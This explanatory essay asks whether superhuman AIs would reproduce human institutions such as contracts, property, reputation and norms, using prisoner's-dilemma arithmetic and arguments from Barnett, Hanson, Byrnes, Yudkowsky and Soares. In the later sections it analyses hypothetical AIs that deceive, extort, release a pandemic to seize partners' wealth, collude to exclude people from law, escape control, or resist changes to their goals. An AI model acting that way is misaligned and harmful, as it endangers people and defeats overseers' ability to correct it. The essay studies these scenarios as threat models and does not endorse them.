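# Whether a superhuman AI would reproduce human social strategies or solve the same problems by other means

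## What it would mean for machines to reproduce human social strategies

People get much of what they want through other people, and they have developed many ways to do it, such as promises, reputations, property, law, firms, and friendship. Some of these are social strategies, meaning ways of getting what one wants when the result depends on what others do. Others are institutions, meaning lasting sets of rules and roles that many parties expect each other to follow. Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about whether machines much more capable than people would deal with one another in these ways or solve the same problems by other means. They disagree partly about facts and partly because the word "reproduce" covers several different claims. A simple trade is enough to distinguish these claims.

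A cloth dealer and a grain dealer in different towns agree to swap a cartload each. Each must send his cart before he knows whether the other has sent his. Both would gain from the swap, but each would gain more by keeping his own load and receiving the other's. Greif (2000), in *The fundamental problem of exchange*, argues that every exchange has this problem because some time always passes between its two halves. A borrower can keep the loan, and an employer can withhold wages once the work is done. So people pass up trades that would benefit them both, unless each can commit beforehand to keep his side of the bargain.

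People have several answers. The dealers may belong to a circle of merchants who talk, so that a cheat loses his future customers. They may sign a contract that a court will enforce. They may be old friends who value the friendship above a cartload of grain, or one of them may be unable to cheat without feeling wretched. Machines might have further options, though these are conjectures about future systems. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that AIs could inspect each other's minds for honesty, redesign themselves so that other AIs can see they are trustworthy, or jointly oversee the building of a new AI that both trust to act for them.

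### Functions, mechanisms and membership

The claim that machines would reproduce human social strategies may be about function (what a practice does), mechanism (how it does it) or membership (who takes part). The functional claim is that machines too would need to make sure deals are kept, deter theft and decide who uses what. The claim about mechanism is that they would do these things with reputations, judges and something like a conscience. The claim about membership is that present arrangements would continue, with people still taking part as owners and parties to contracts.

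If two AI systems replaced the dealers, each could read the other's code, confirm that the other would send its goods, and then send its own. Inspecting the code would serve the same function as a contract, but the mechanism would not involve courts, gossip or friendship, and neither party would be human.

AIs could also keep the mechanism without extending membership to people. They might respect property among themselves, and give thieves a bad reputation, yet still take what belongs to people. The supplement compares this to a farmer taking eggs from a hen, which nobody sees as evidence that he is a thief. Membership therefore needs separate treatment. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Give AIs a stake in the future*, expects AIs to outcompete people economically and concludes that humanity's whole stake in the future then depends on whether present laws, contracts and property rights survive.

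Even the claim about function, the most modest of the three, could fail. According to the supplement, it is plausible that a single AI will come to dominate all its rivals, or that several will build one successor to represent their combined goals. A system with no partners has nobody to hold to a bargain, so both contracts and the problem they solve would disappear.

Function is usually easier to observe than mechanism, as a dispute among economic historians shows. In the eleventh century, the Maghribi traders of the Mediterranean sent goods to overseas agents they could barely supervise. Greif's *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* attributed the trade's success to a coalition of merchants who relied on reputation where courts were of limited help. Edwards and Ogilvie answered in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (2008) that the traders used formal legal mechanisms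 and did business with outsiders, and that none of Greif's examples shows a coalition at work. Greif replied in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* that less than one percent of the content of the surviving documents deals with any legal activity. That figure is suggestive but not decisive, because a court that everyone fears may leave few traces. Greif himself had pointed out in 2000 that an institution for enforcing contracts, like an army in peacetime, should be judged by how little it has to be used. Similarly, a record of AIs dealing honestly with each other would show that something made them keep their word, but it wouldn't identify the mechanism.

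### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on the choices of others, strip the dealers' problem down to the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate (send the goods) or defect (keep them), and neither knows the other's choice in advance. The name comes from a story about two suspects under separate questioning, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) also tells it as a trade. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer Rose's red one, Rose would prefer his, and each would like best of all to end up with both. Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, gave the game these payoffs:

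| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 for each | 0 for the cooperator, 5 for the other |
| **Defect** | 5 for the defector, 0 for the other | 1 for each |

If the grain dealer sends his cart, the cloth dealer earns 5 by cheating and 3 by sending hers. If he keeps it, she earns 1 by cheating and 0 by sending. She earns more by cheating either way, and so does he, so both cheat and end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. This argument depends only on the order of the numbers. If each dealer's own load were worth 1 to its owner and the other's load worth 3, a successful cheat would hold goods worth 4 instead of 5, but the reasoning would be the same.

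Axelrod wanted to study the problem in its bare form, so he ruled out the ways players might escape it. His players can't make enforceable threats or commitments, be sure of the other's next move, or learn about the other by watching how it treats third parties. They also can't leave the game, get rid of the other player, or change the other's payoffs. Human institutions do many of the things these rules exclude. Courts enforce commitments made in contracts, and reputation helps people predict how someone will act. Inspecting a program's code would also help others predict its actions, but from the code itself rather than from its past conduct.

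Conscience changes the payoffs. If every act of cheating loses 3 points, the 5 becomes 2 and the 1 becomes −2, so sending the goods scores higher whatever the other dealer does. Either a judge's fine or guilt could take off those 3 points. For this choice the two are interchangeable, which is what it means for different mechanisms to serve one function. But a fine requires somebody to discover the cheating and somebody willing to punish it, and Greif insists that the motives of those people need explaining as well. Guilt requires neither detection nor punishment by others, but it only restrains people who feel it.

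### Equilibrium and convention

An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no party gains by changing its own alone. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cheating is the only equilibrium, but when the game is repeated, cooperation can be one too. Suppose the dealers expect to trade indefinitely, and each round counts for a fraction *w* of the one before, because people care less about later gains and because any round may be the last. Each dealer follows the rule Axelrod calls permanent retaliation, which is to cooperate until the other cheats and never again after that. Honest dealing then earns 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + ..., or 3/(1 − *w*). Cheating at once earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). When *w* is 0.9, honesty earns 30 and cheating 14. At 0.5 both earn 6, and below 0.5 cheating earns more.

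So when the future matters enough, two dealers who follow this rule are in equilibrium. But two dealers who always cheat are also in equilibrium, since neither gains by being the only honest one. The payoffs don't determine which equilibrium the dealers reach.

A convention is an equilibrium that people follow because others do, when other equilibria would also serve. Driving on the right is the standard example. The philosopher David Lewis gave the classic analysis in 1969, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account as still, arguably, the received view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Lewis's definition requires that everyone in a group conforms to some regularity, expects the others to conform, and wants everyone to conform so long as nearly everyone does. It also requires that the group could have followed some other regularity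 instead, and that all of this is common knowledge.

Property and promises fit Lewis's account of convention only loosely. David Hume traced both to convention in the eighteenth century. The economist Robert Sugden later described property as a rule for disputes, under which people fight for what they already hold and give way otherwise. Someone who follows that rule would prefer that everybody else always gave way, so it fails Lewis's test that followers want general conformity. Sugden still counts it as a convention, and his wider usage is more helpful here because property and reciprocity are among the practices that machines might or might not keep.

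Conventions make it harder to predict convergence, in which different minds or processes arrive at the same solution because the problem favours it. Drivers who share a road, human or not, have reason to agree on a side, but no reason to choose the right over the left. Many human institutions probably have a core that the problem favours and details that come from history. According to the Stanford entry, several philosophers now treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree, which depends partly on how likely a given solution was to emerge. A machine society could therefore have rules of ownership, as human society does, but differ in nearly every particular rule.

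A norm is more than a convention because people uphold it by approval and disapproval or by punishment. Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms, since others who expect and want me to conform will reproach or distrust me if I don't. Margaret Gilbert objected that they need not, because rational agents could keep to a convention without regarding it as a norm or punishing anyone who broke it. Her point was about Lewis's definition, but machines that coordinated smoothly and never resented a breach would fit her description.

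### Optimisation, and two ways of valuing a thing

Optimisation is a search for options that score high on some measure, whether by evolution, training or planning. Axelrod showed that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, if the future counts for enough, no strategy is best regardless of the other player's, so there is no single best strategy for a search to find or for humans to have found already. A player should cheat a partner who always cheats, but should never cheat first against one who retaliates permanently. A chess player can safely assume that the opponent will make the most damaging move available, because one side's gain is the other's loss, but in the repeated dilemma the same assumption leads to endless mutual punishment. The strategy an optimiser finds will therefore depend on the strategies expected of the other players.

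It also matters whether an agent values its strategy instrumentally, as a means to something else, or terminally, for itself. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another page of the Yudkowsky and Soares supplement, illustrates the difference. People open car doors to get into cars and would find it odd to want a drug that made opening them a delight. A chess player protects pawns when that helps to win and probably plays worse if he grows fond of them. Human curiosity is partly terminal, since people enjoy finding things out whether or not the knowledge is useful. A different kind of mind could investigate just as thoroughly without enjoying it, by estimating how useful each piece of information would be. The page makes much the same argument about happiness and the taste for novelty, then extends it to most of human psychology, including friendship and honour. But friendship and honour also depend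 on how others respond to them, whereas curiosity and boredom mainly concern how a mind explores the world, so applying the argument to social life requires separate justification.

An agent that keeps promises only because honesty pays and one that cares about keeping its word for its own sake behave identically for most of a long relationship. The difference would show at the end. If two traders know which round is their last, cheating in that round can't harm their future trade, so the first kind of agent will cheat. Its partner foresees this and has no reason to cooperate in the round before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so cooperation fails from the start. The second kind of agent may keep its word even in the last round.

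### How today's systems are made

How people build a machine affects which of these ways of valuing it ends up with, and today's leading systems go through two broad stages of training. In the first, the developer has a language model predict the next fragment of text, or token, and adjusts it towards what the text actually contained. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports a corpus of more than 10 trillion tokens, including ordinary prose, computer code and synthetic text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.5 says its reasoning models learn through this process to refine their thinking and try different strategies. The second stage seems to be growing in importance. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news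 account of that year's *International AI Safety Report*, improvements in capability increasingly come from work done after the initial training.

The first stage favours human strategies, whether or not they are the most effective, because a model that predicts human writing well has to pick up how people bargain, promise, apologise and bear grudges. When the second stage rewards results, a strange method that works earns the same reward as a human one. But Anthropic's summary also lists preference data used in reinforcement learning, and where the reward depends on which answers people prefer, the second stage can reinforce human manners too.

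There are three views of what would happen. The first is that capable machines would keep human institutions because the problems behind them persist. Guive argues this in *The case for AI property rights* about the need to coordinate on stable ownership. The second is that human practices are only one way to solve these problems, and optimisation would find others. The third is that machines would start with human strategies, because they would have learned from people and would have to live among them, and would redesign those strategies once they could.

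## The view that capable machines would keep human institutions

People who expect machines to keep human institutions usually start with the origins of those institutions. A machine with a different history would have no particular reason to respect property if people did so only because evolution had built that respect into their brains. But if people devised property because it solved a problem, a machine with the same problem might devise it too, or see the sense in keeping the existing institution.

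### Institutions as something people learned

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Matthew Barnett (2024) proposed giving AIs legal freedoms so that a system whose aims differed from its makers' could pursue them openly instead of deceiving people or trying to escape. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, doubted in the comments that such a system would stay within the law. Barnett answered with an account of human social behaviour.

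He thinks people's innate motives are mostly simple and bodily, such as preferring a room at 20 degrees to one at 10. People then worked out, by trial and error, how to get what they want through others. Early humans had no contract law or banks. Societies adopted them because they helped people cooperate, and people only later came to feel that they ought to honour contracts. If that feeling grew out of the need to coordinate, rational AIs should acquire something like it, at least when they face "similar problems in similar situations".

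Barnett's example is an AI about as capable as a person that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. If it steals wire, the authorities may shut it down and end its production, but if the law lets it own property, it can earn money and buy the wire. It obeys the law without caring about it. Barnett makes an exception for an AI that wants to steal for the sake of stealing, but he expects such agents to be a small subset of the possible ones. This expectation is an intuition about possible minds, and developers don't choose their systems at random from among them.

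He also appeals to the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that conflicting aims aren't enough to explain war between rational parties. Say two states dispute territory worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 20 by fighting, whether it won or not. Each can expect 50 − 20 = 30 from fighting, so both would do better with any division that gives each side more than 30. If they fight anyway, something must have stopped them from reaching or trusting a settlement. On this view, AIs and people who want different things have a bargaining problem, which is the kind of problem people use institutions to solve.

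### Law between parties who want different things

The economist Robin Hanson's case for law doesn't depend on AIs acquiring human motives. He thinks people should judge future robots much as they would choose a new country if they had to leave their own. They would look for a place where employers wanted their skills, goods were cheap and they had little to fear from thieves. They probably wouldn't base the choice on surveys of the inhabitants' values. If robots get what they want mainly through trade, their trading partners needn't care much what that is, but both sides need a law they accept as a good enough way to settle disputes.

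*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson on the forum LessWrong, grants his point where each party's wants concern only itself. If I want pleasure for myself, it makes no difference to me whether you want pleasure for yourself or would rather play croquet. But an AI that wanted your welfare above all else would in principle do far more for you than a trading partner would. Hanson's answer concerns feasibility. In *Chalmers Reply #2* he considers the philosopher David Chalmers's ideal of AI systems that provably have benign values and provably pass them on to every system they build. Hanson thinks it would be easier and safer for older generations to pay younger ones, under enforceable contracts, to keep particular loyalties, and says there are many successful historical analogies.

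Such contracts need enforcing, and it isn't obvious why the strong would keep enforcing them for the weak. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson asks why short people don't rise up one night and kill all the tall people. Most societies contain many groups that could seize power if they coordinated, yet they rarely do. Coordinating takes effort, so the victims must own enough to make it worthwhile. Once a majority has preyed on one group, it can more easily do so again, and everyone who joined in has to wonder who will be next. Victims who live and work among the rest also hear of the plan early, so they can retaliate against whoever proposed it or suggest another target. Their friends and customers would also suffer from their loss.

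Guive makes the same argument with Alaska, whose wealth, excluding federal property, he puts at roughly $1 trillion. The other states could change the law and take that wealth. But if expropriation became normal, each of them might be next, and even those that kept their property would find little to buy, because people stop working and investing when others may seize the proceeds.

A commenter on Hanson's post objected that genocide has hardly been rare in the past two hundred years. Hanson's account allows for this, since he says violence is more common between groups separated by geography or culture, and that slaves and other sharply segregated classes have rebelled. He therefore makes his argument conditional on robots staying well integrated into society and gaining power gradually while respecting the law at every step. These conditions matter mainly for people's safety. Among AIs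 alone, the argument requires only that there be enough AIs of comparable strength that a coalition can't easily rob one of them, and no obvious stopping point that would assure the robbers that they won't be robbed next.

### Intelligence as a social product

Barnett and Hanson both treat institutions as tools that separate agents use on each other. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue instead that intelligence itself comes from social organisation. They reject the common idea of a single machine that improves itself until it surpasses everyone else. In their history, each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new way of combining minds. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, and language let knowledge build up across generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy then stored social intelligence outside individual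 minds. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what the accounting system did for the economy, and they consider the system more intelligent than he was.

As evidence from current systems, Evans and colleagues cite a study of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B that two of them wrote with several other researchers. Both are reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The study found that the models' reasoning resembles a conversation among speakers with different points of view, who argue with, question and check each other. Accuracy on hard problems rose when the researchers strengthened this pattern, which suggests that the arguing contributes to the answer. The pattern also grew when training rewarded only correct answers. Evans and colleagues conclude that the models are rediscovering, through optimisation alone, that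 good reasoning is a social process.

"Alone" is too strong, because the models had learned to predict human writing, which is full of argument, before anyone rewarded them for accuracy. Notably, though, training for results strengthened this human pattern when it could have weakened it. But the voices inside one model share a single reward and cannot steal from one another, so the finding is relevant to how minds divide the work of thinking, but much less so to promises or property.

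The three authors propose "institutional alignment" for dealings between separate agents. They compare today's usual method, training a model on human judgements of its answers, to a parent correcting a child, and say it can't scale to billions of agents. Human societies, they argue, rely on lasting templates such as courtrooms, markets and bureaucracies, and large AI systems will need digital equivalents. A courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. An AI at a labour department might audit a company's hiring algorithm for bias, and an AI in the judiciary might check risk assessments made by an AI in the executive. They credit the founders of the United States with this idea of using power to check power.

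Much of this proposal is advice to builders. Claiming that AI systems ought to have courts is different from claiming that very capable AIs, left to themselves, would set up courts or keep them. The proposal does include an idea that Barnett's side needs, that an institution might work through its roles without depending on the virtue of the agents who fill them.

### What the repeated game permits

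The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how much of this case holds for players with no human psychology. In the cloth and grain dealers' game, where each dealer would answer cheating with permanent retaliation, honesty could last if *w*, the weight of each round relative to the one before, was at least 0.5.

That threshold is the *w* at which a dealer's gain from cheating equals his later losses. He gains 2 today and loses 2 in every later round. Those later losses are worth 2*w*/(1 − *w*) today, which equals 2 when *w* is 0.5.

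The same reasoning works for other payoffs. Write *T* for the temptation to cheat (5), *R* for the reward of mutual honesty (3) and *P* for the result of mutual cheating (1). Honesty pays when

*R*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *T* + *wP*/(1 − *w*).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − *w*) and rearranging gives

*w* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Delaying the cheating doesn't help, because a dealer faces the same expected future in every round. The threat is also credible, since once each dealer expects the other to cheat forever, cheating is his own best reply, and he doesn't need to be angry to carry out the punishment. The derivation doesn't depend on what the players are made of. If neither is impatient but each round has a one in ten chance of being the last, *w* is 0.9 whether they are merchants or programs.

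In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*), Salib and Goldstein (2026) use this kind of reasoning to argue that AIs should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm done to them, much as corporations can. People and AIs could then make many small, mutually beneficial trades, and the prospect of more would make peace, rather than conflict, the best strategy for both sides. They add that catastrophic conflict could still arise in many ways even with these rights. In the arithmetic above, the lost future is worth 18 when *w* is 0.9, so a dealer will pass up a cheat that gains him 2 but take one that gains him 20. Splitting a large deal into small ones therefore helps by keeping the gain from each cheat below the value of the relationship.

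This shows that honesty can last once the dealers expect it of each other. Constant cheating is also an equilibrium, and it holds at any value of *w*. When *w* is 0.9, two dealers who always cheat end up with 10 each, when honesty would have earned them 30 each, and neither can reach 30 by changing strategy alone.

A small group of cooperators can do better than the cheats around them, however. Suppose a few newcomers cooperate with each partner until that partner cheats them. A newcomer earns 30 from dealing with another newcomer and 9 from dealing with a cheat (nothing in the first round, then 1 in each round after that), while the cheats earn 10 from each other. If a fraction *q* of a newcomer's dealings are with other newcomers, he does better than the cheats when 30*q* + 9(1 − *q*) > 10, which means *q* must be above 1/21, or just under 5 percent. Axelrod made the same calculation for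 tit for tat, a milder strategy that answers each act of cheating with one of its own. So players who are patient and can choose some of their partners can escape general cheating, whether or not they are human.

The repeated game also has many cooperative equilibria, some of which few people would call fair. Suppose the cloth dealer cheats in every fifth round, the grain dealer tolerates it, and any other breach ends the relationship. At a *w* of 0.9, even in the round when he is about to lose his cart, the grain dealer can expect about 23 if he tolerates the cheating and only 10 if he breaks off. So he accepts the periodic loss, and neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. The general result, known as the folk theorem, is that if players are patient enough, nearly any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure on its own can be an equilibrium. Honest trade between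 equals is one such outcome, so repeated play makes human-like cooperation possible among machines but doesn't determine that they will adopt it.

### Whether norms need people who care about them

Byrnes objects that people stay in the honest equilibrium because they seldom look for ways to deceive. Most people never think of stealing, for example, so they don't weigh the risk and decide against it. Byrnes first wrote that a competent AI would inevitably act deceptively whenever it wanted something that others didn't want it to have. He later softened this to a claim that it would brainstorm deceptive strategies and might or might not find a good one. He suspects that anyone who studied how to get away with crimes for months, as seriously as people study a profession, would find some with a negligible chance of discovery.

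He accepts that particular norms are cultural, so evidence that people invented contract law doesn't count against his view. He thinks the drive to follow whatever norms prevail is innate. Most people care a great deal about how they look to those they respect, though to them it feels like doing the right thing. An AI might learn every human norm and still lack this drive.

Byrnes thinks the drive supports institutions that seem to run on incentives. He supposes that perhaps 1 percent of people are sociopaths, meaning people who don't care about norms for their own sake. His percentages are illustrative and don't come from a study. The other 99 percent will expose and shame norm violators even when doing so hurts them somewhat, so almost any norm can last. Such a society can also fairly easily find police, judges, soldiers and tax officials who are nearly all honest. In a population that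 was 99 percent sociopaths, those officials would be sociopaths too, and designers would have to consider who could physically reach the weapons and the money. Byrnes compares this to cryptocurrency, where engineers treat every participant as a possible thief. For such a society, he would replace the word "norm" with talk of rules that hard power enforces against defectors. The defectors might include the enforcers themselves or a broad coalition that sees a better arrangement for its members.

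If he is right, the roles that Evans and colleagues describe depend more on the people who fill them than Evans and colleagues suppose. A courtroom works no matter who the judge is only because most potential judges would be ashamed to take a bribe.

Barnett had answered an earlier version of the objection. People rarely plan frauds, he said, because frauds tend to fail, since societies have evolved ways to discourage and punish them. If cheating reliably worked, people would imitate the successful cheats until deception became normal. His example was students using ChatGPT for their schoolwork, which spread despite the rules because it works. He expected schools to respond with something like supervised work in class, which would make honesty the better strategy again.

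The example partly supports both men. Many students cheated once it became easy, so their attachment to the norm was weaker than Byrnes's account might suggest. But Barnett expects schools to repair the damage, and someone at a school has to care enough about honest work to do that. Barnett says norms last because people don't gain by breaking them. In a large group, whether they gain depends partly on how many others are willing to report and punish offenders, and Byrnes thinks AIs might lack that willingness.

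Suppose a cheater loses the benefits of future cooperation only if somebody reports him, which happens with probability *p*. At a *w* of 0.9 his expected loss is 18*p*, so an ordinary cheat that gains him 2 is no longer worthwhile once *p* reaches 1/9, or about 11 percent. Now suppose ten bystanders see each cheat, and only those who care about the norm report it. If 99 percent of bystanders care, a report is practically certain. If 1 percent care, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent, and cheating is worthwhile. With twelve bystanders the chance rises to 11.4 percent, and cheating is no longer worthwhile. Byrnes is right that the same rules can fail when the population changes, but in this example adding two witnesses makes them work again. A reward for reporting would also work, even if no bystander cared about the norm, provided that someone reliable paid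 the reward and caught false reports.

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much more policing a society of selfish agents would need. Yudkowsky wrote that if people were genuinely selfish, the economy would fall apart or at least need vastly more policing. Hanson replied in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* that economists understand well how selfish creatures cooperate. Their simplest models assume people who are selfish, live forever, know everything and make no mistakes, so to a first approximation an economist can't tell whether the agents in a model are human or AI. He thought a selfish society might spend somewhat more on policing, but not vastly more, though neither man gave a figure. Hanson acknowledges that the same models usually assume every deal is perfectly enforced, which weakens his argument because the dispute is about enforcement.

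In a reply reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Yudkowsky explains that he had meant selfish beings with human attention spans, who can't monitor everyone they employ. An AI could monitor all its investments at once and read its advisers' source code. He therefore expected AIs to cooperate well, but he feared they would easily agree to cut people out of their legal systems. If he is right, a population of Byrnes's sociopaths could avoid general cheating, but it would rely on inspection for much of what conscience does in people.

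Byrnes also argues that an AI that can own property makes more paperclips than one that can't, but one that can also start a pandemic might make more still, since AIs don't fall ill. He imagines an AI whose human partners are managing their side of a contract badly. Killing them could double its expected wealth, with a 40 percent chance of getting caught. In the game above, a 40 percent chance of losing a future worth 18 outweighs any gain up to 7.2, which is more than enough to deter ordinary cheating but not cheating for a big enough prize. Barnett replied that in the near term a pandemic would bring a recession and a human backlash, but that depends on how much power people still hold.

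Fearon's argument is less reassuring here than it seemed. In principle, the AI and its partners could find a bargain that both prefer to a pandemic, but the AI would be extorting money in exchange for not causing one. Byrnes notes that it could come back five minutes later and ask for more. An AI planning a secret attack also can't bargain over it without revealing it. These cases are exceptions that Fearon's theory already allows, since he counted hidden information and the inability to make binding commitments among the causes of war.

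### How much depends on similar situations

Barnett's conclusion that AIs will adopt motives similar to those of humans applies only when they face similar problems in similar situations. His paperclip maker is about as capable as a person, and the law restrains it because others can shut it down. Others may not be able to shut down machines much more capable than people.

Hanson's kind of argument, though, depends on each agent's power relative to everyone else combined. A thousand superhuman AIs of roughly equal strength would have as much to fear from each other as a thousand people do, so each would have reason to want a law that the rest would enforce. A single AI stronger than all the others together would have no such reason. Between these extremes, law gets weaker as fewer agents hold power, since three agents can arrange a betrayal far more easily than three million. So AIs could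 have reason to uphold law among themselves but not between themselves and people.

Punishment might also work differently because, as Hanson notes, AIs could copy themselves and save backups. Prison takes years from a person's only life, whereas deactivating one copy of an agent may do it little harm if another copy carries on with the same aims. A fine would still hurt the agent if its copies shared property, and a bad reputation would hurt it if other traders could tell which copies belonged together. Liability and credit records therefore look more likely to survive than prisons. But an agent that could abandon its name along with a disgraced copy would escape both liability and its credit record, and its *w* with any given partner would fall towards zero.

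Even if people learned their institutions by trial and error, as Barnett argues, AIs might not learn the same ones. People kept what worked for beings who forget, lie convincingly and can attend to only a few things at a time. Courts question witnesses because nobody can replay what happened. Employers pay bonuses and promote people partly because they can't watch everyone at work. AIs that kept complete records, or that could examine each other as Yudkowsky expects, would still have disputes to settle and agents to supervise, but they would have less need of witnesses and bonuses.

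## The view that optimisation would find other means

Barnett expects machines to develop humanlike habits despite their different origin, because they will face the same kinds of problems as humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that machines would face many of these problems but doubt that they would develop the same habits in response. They make the case most fully in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where their main example is that calculation could replace curiosity.

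### Curiosity as a calculation

A curious person who notices an odd-looking patch of ground may dig there for no particular reason and find buried treasure. A mind without curiosity could still decide whether to dig by working out whether it was worth the effort. Suppose treasure is worth 100 times the effort of digging, so that digging breaks even when the chance of finding treasure is 1 percent. If one odd patch in fifty hides treasure, the chance is 2 percent and the average return is twice the effort, so the mind should dig. If the chance is 0.1 percent, the average return is only a tenth of the effort, so it should walk on.

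A mind can also benefit from improving its estimate before it decides. The value of information is the difference between the results a decision-maker can expect with and without it. If a patch has a 0.5 percent chance of treasure, digging there loses 0.5 on average, so without more information the mind leaves the patch alone and gets 0. Now suppose that scraping the surface always reveals a sign when there is treasure, but also gives a false sign on one empty patch in ten. About 10.45 percent of scrapes will show a sign, and a sign raises the chance of treasure to nearly 4.8 percent, which is enough to justify digging. A mind that digs only after a sign collects 0.5 on average and spends about 0.1 on digging, so the scrape is worth about 0.4. If the chance of treasure is 0.1 percent, a sign raises it only to just under 1 percent. The mind wouldn't dig with or without a sign, so the scrape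 is worth nothing.

Yudkowsky and Soares think human instinct already contains rough estimates of how likely an investigation is to be useful. A strange squawking in the bathroom makes people very curious and discoloured soil makes them slightly curious, but nobody wakes up wondering whether their hand is still attached. Natural selection shaped these reactions according to what had proved useful. Another kind of mind could study when idle investigation had been useful, recognise that some information is useful for reasons nobody foresaw, and set aside time to look for more. It could also correct its estimates much faster than evolution corrects instincts. People long found Thor's anger a satisfying explanation of lightning, and students today are often bored by the physics even though it is far more useful.

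Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a mind without a drive such as curiosity has no reason to add it. They imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. It can foresee that if it rebuilt itself to pursue happiness, it would be happy and never want to change back, but would make fewer cubes. Since it judges the change by its present aims, it declines, just as a person would decline a pill that caused an obsession with cubes. They think an AI that started with a curiosity drive might even replace it with a more efficient calculation.

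A calculation can serve the same purpose as a drive and still lead to very different behaviour. In another example from proponents of this view, a superintelligence wants tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to make it from. It might spend a million years and one galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then turn the remaining galaxies into the best one and never vary it again. It explores only while that helps it find a better recipe, whereas people get bored even with things they like. The same difference would matter in social life, because a partner that is loyal only while loyalty serves its goals will leave when it no longer does.

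Yudkowsky and Soares think pure calculation is the most likely outcome for a superintelligence, but not a guaranteed one. Language models might come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as people did, or they might achieve the same results in a third way. Yudkowsky and Soares are more confident that AIs won't care about curiosity in its human form.

### Honour, friendship and fairness

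Yudkowsky and Soares extend the argument to honour and friendship in only a sentence or two. Its first step, that other means can serve the same purpose, does seem to apply to them. People get help from friends when they need it, and an agent could secure help by keeping track of favours and repaying them promptly. In *Sympathetic Minds*, an earlier essay, Yudkowsky imagines aliens with no fellow feeling. He thinks they might trade with people, keep treaties because they had calculated the consequences of reprisal, and even cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but they would never be anyone's friends.

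The second step, that a mind has no reason to add a drive it lacks, is harder to extend to social life. A digger's feelings about digging don't affect buried treasure, but trading partners care about each other's motives. Suppose the cloth and grain dealers know that they will trade exactly ten times. If both keep their word only when it benefits them, neither will do so in the last trade, which removes the reason to do so in the one before, and so on back to the first. They finish with 10 each. Two dealers who would keep their word regardless, and know this about each other, finish with 30 each. So if the titanium cube maker could give itself a lasting commitment to honest dealing, and prove this to a similarly committed partner, it would have 20 more to spend on cubes. Its present aims would then give it a reason to add the commitment.

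Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that this commitment needn't resemble a human conscience. The AI would need only a rule, covering certain kinds of trade, that it couldn't secretly drop. It could still care only about cubes. This seems right to me about feelings, but they would be conceding something to Barnett. An agent that binds itself to win trust is doing what people do when they make a promise or sign a contract, even if the mechanism is different.

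Fairness complicates this further. Say two parties have 100 to divide. One makes a single offer, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. A responder who will accept any positive amount can expect an offer of 1. One known to refuse anything below 40 can expect an offer of 40. Among people, resentment helps make such refusals believable, because people who feel insulted often turn down money. A calculating agent could use a fixed threshold instead. But if it chose a threshold of 60 while everyone else insisted on keeping at least half, it would never reach an agreement as a responder. An agent can replace curiosity with a better calculation on its own, but to replace a shared standard of fair division, it also has to persuade others to accept the new one. So the argument from curiosity is weaker for practices that work only because other parties expect them, even if those parties are also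 machines.

### What Wade's beetles did

Yudkowsky thinks people overrate familiar solutions because of the way they search for them. His essay *Anthropomorphic Optimism* (2008) illustrates this with an episode from biology. Before 1966, some biologists believed that predators limited their breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. In Vero Wynne-Edwards's version, as outlined in Sinervo's university course notes *Levels of Selection* (1997), groups whose members limit their own reproduction don't strip their food supply, so they are less likely to die out and the trait persists. G. C. Williams and others replied that an animal which bred freely in a restrained group would leave more offspring than its neighbours, and its descendants would take over.

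Restraint can evolve in principle. In a longer account, *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, Yudkowsky gives the condition as

*C*/*B* < *F*ₛₜ.

Here *C* is what the animal loses by restraint, *B* is what its neighbours gain, and *F*ₛₜ is the average relatedness between the animal and those neighbours. If a fox gives up one cub and the spared rabbits let its neighbours raise five more, relatedness has to be above 0.2. Yudkowsky also cites a simulation in which altruists lose 3 percent of their fitness and an all-altruist group is twice as fit as an all-selfish one. Altruists and selfish animals coexist when each group has 25 animals, but the selfish ones take over completely when each group has 50. He concludes that restraint was possible but very unlikely under natural conditions.

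Researchers can create more favourable conditions for group selection in a laboratory. In *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, Wade (1976) applied selection to whole populations of flour beetles every 37 days, favouring populations with many adults in some lines and those with few in others. After nine rounds, populations averaged 178 beetles in the lines selected for large size and 20 in the lines selected for small size, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*.

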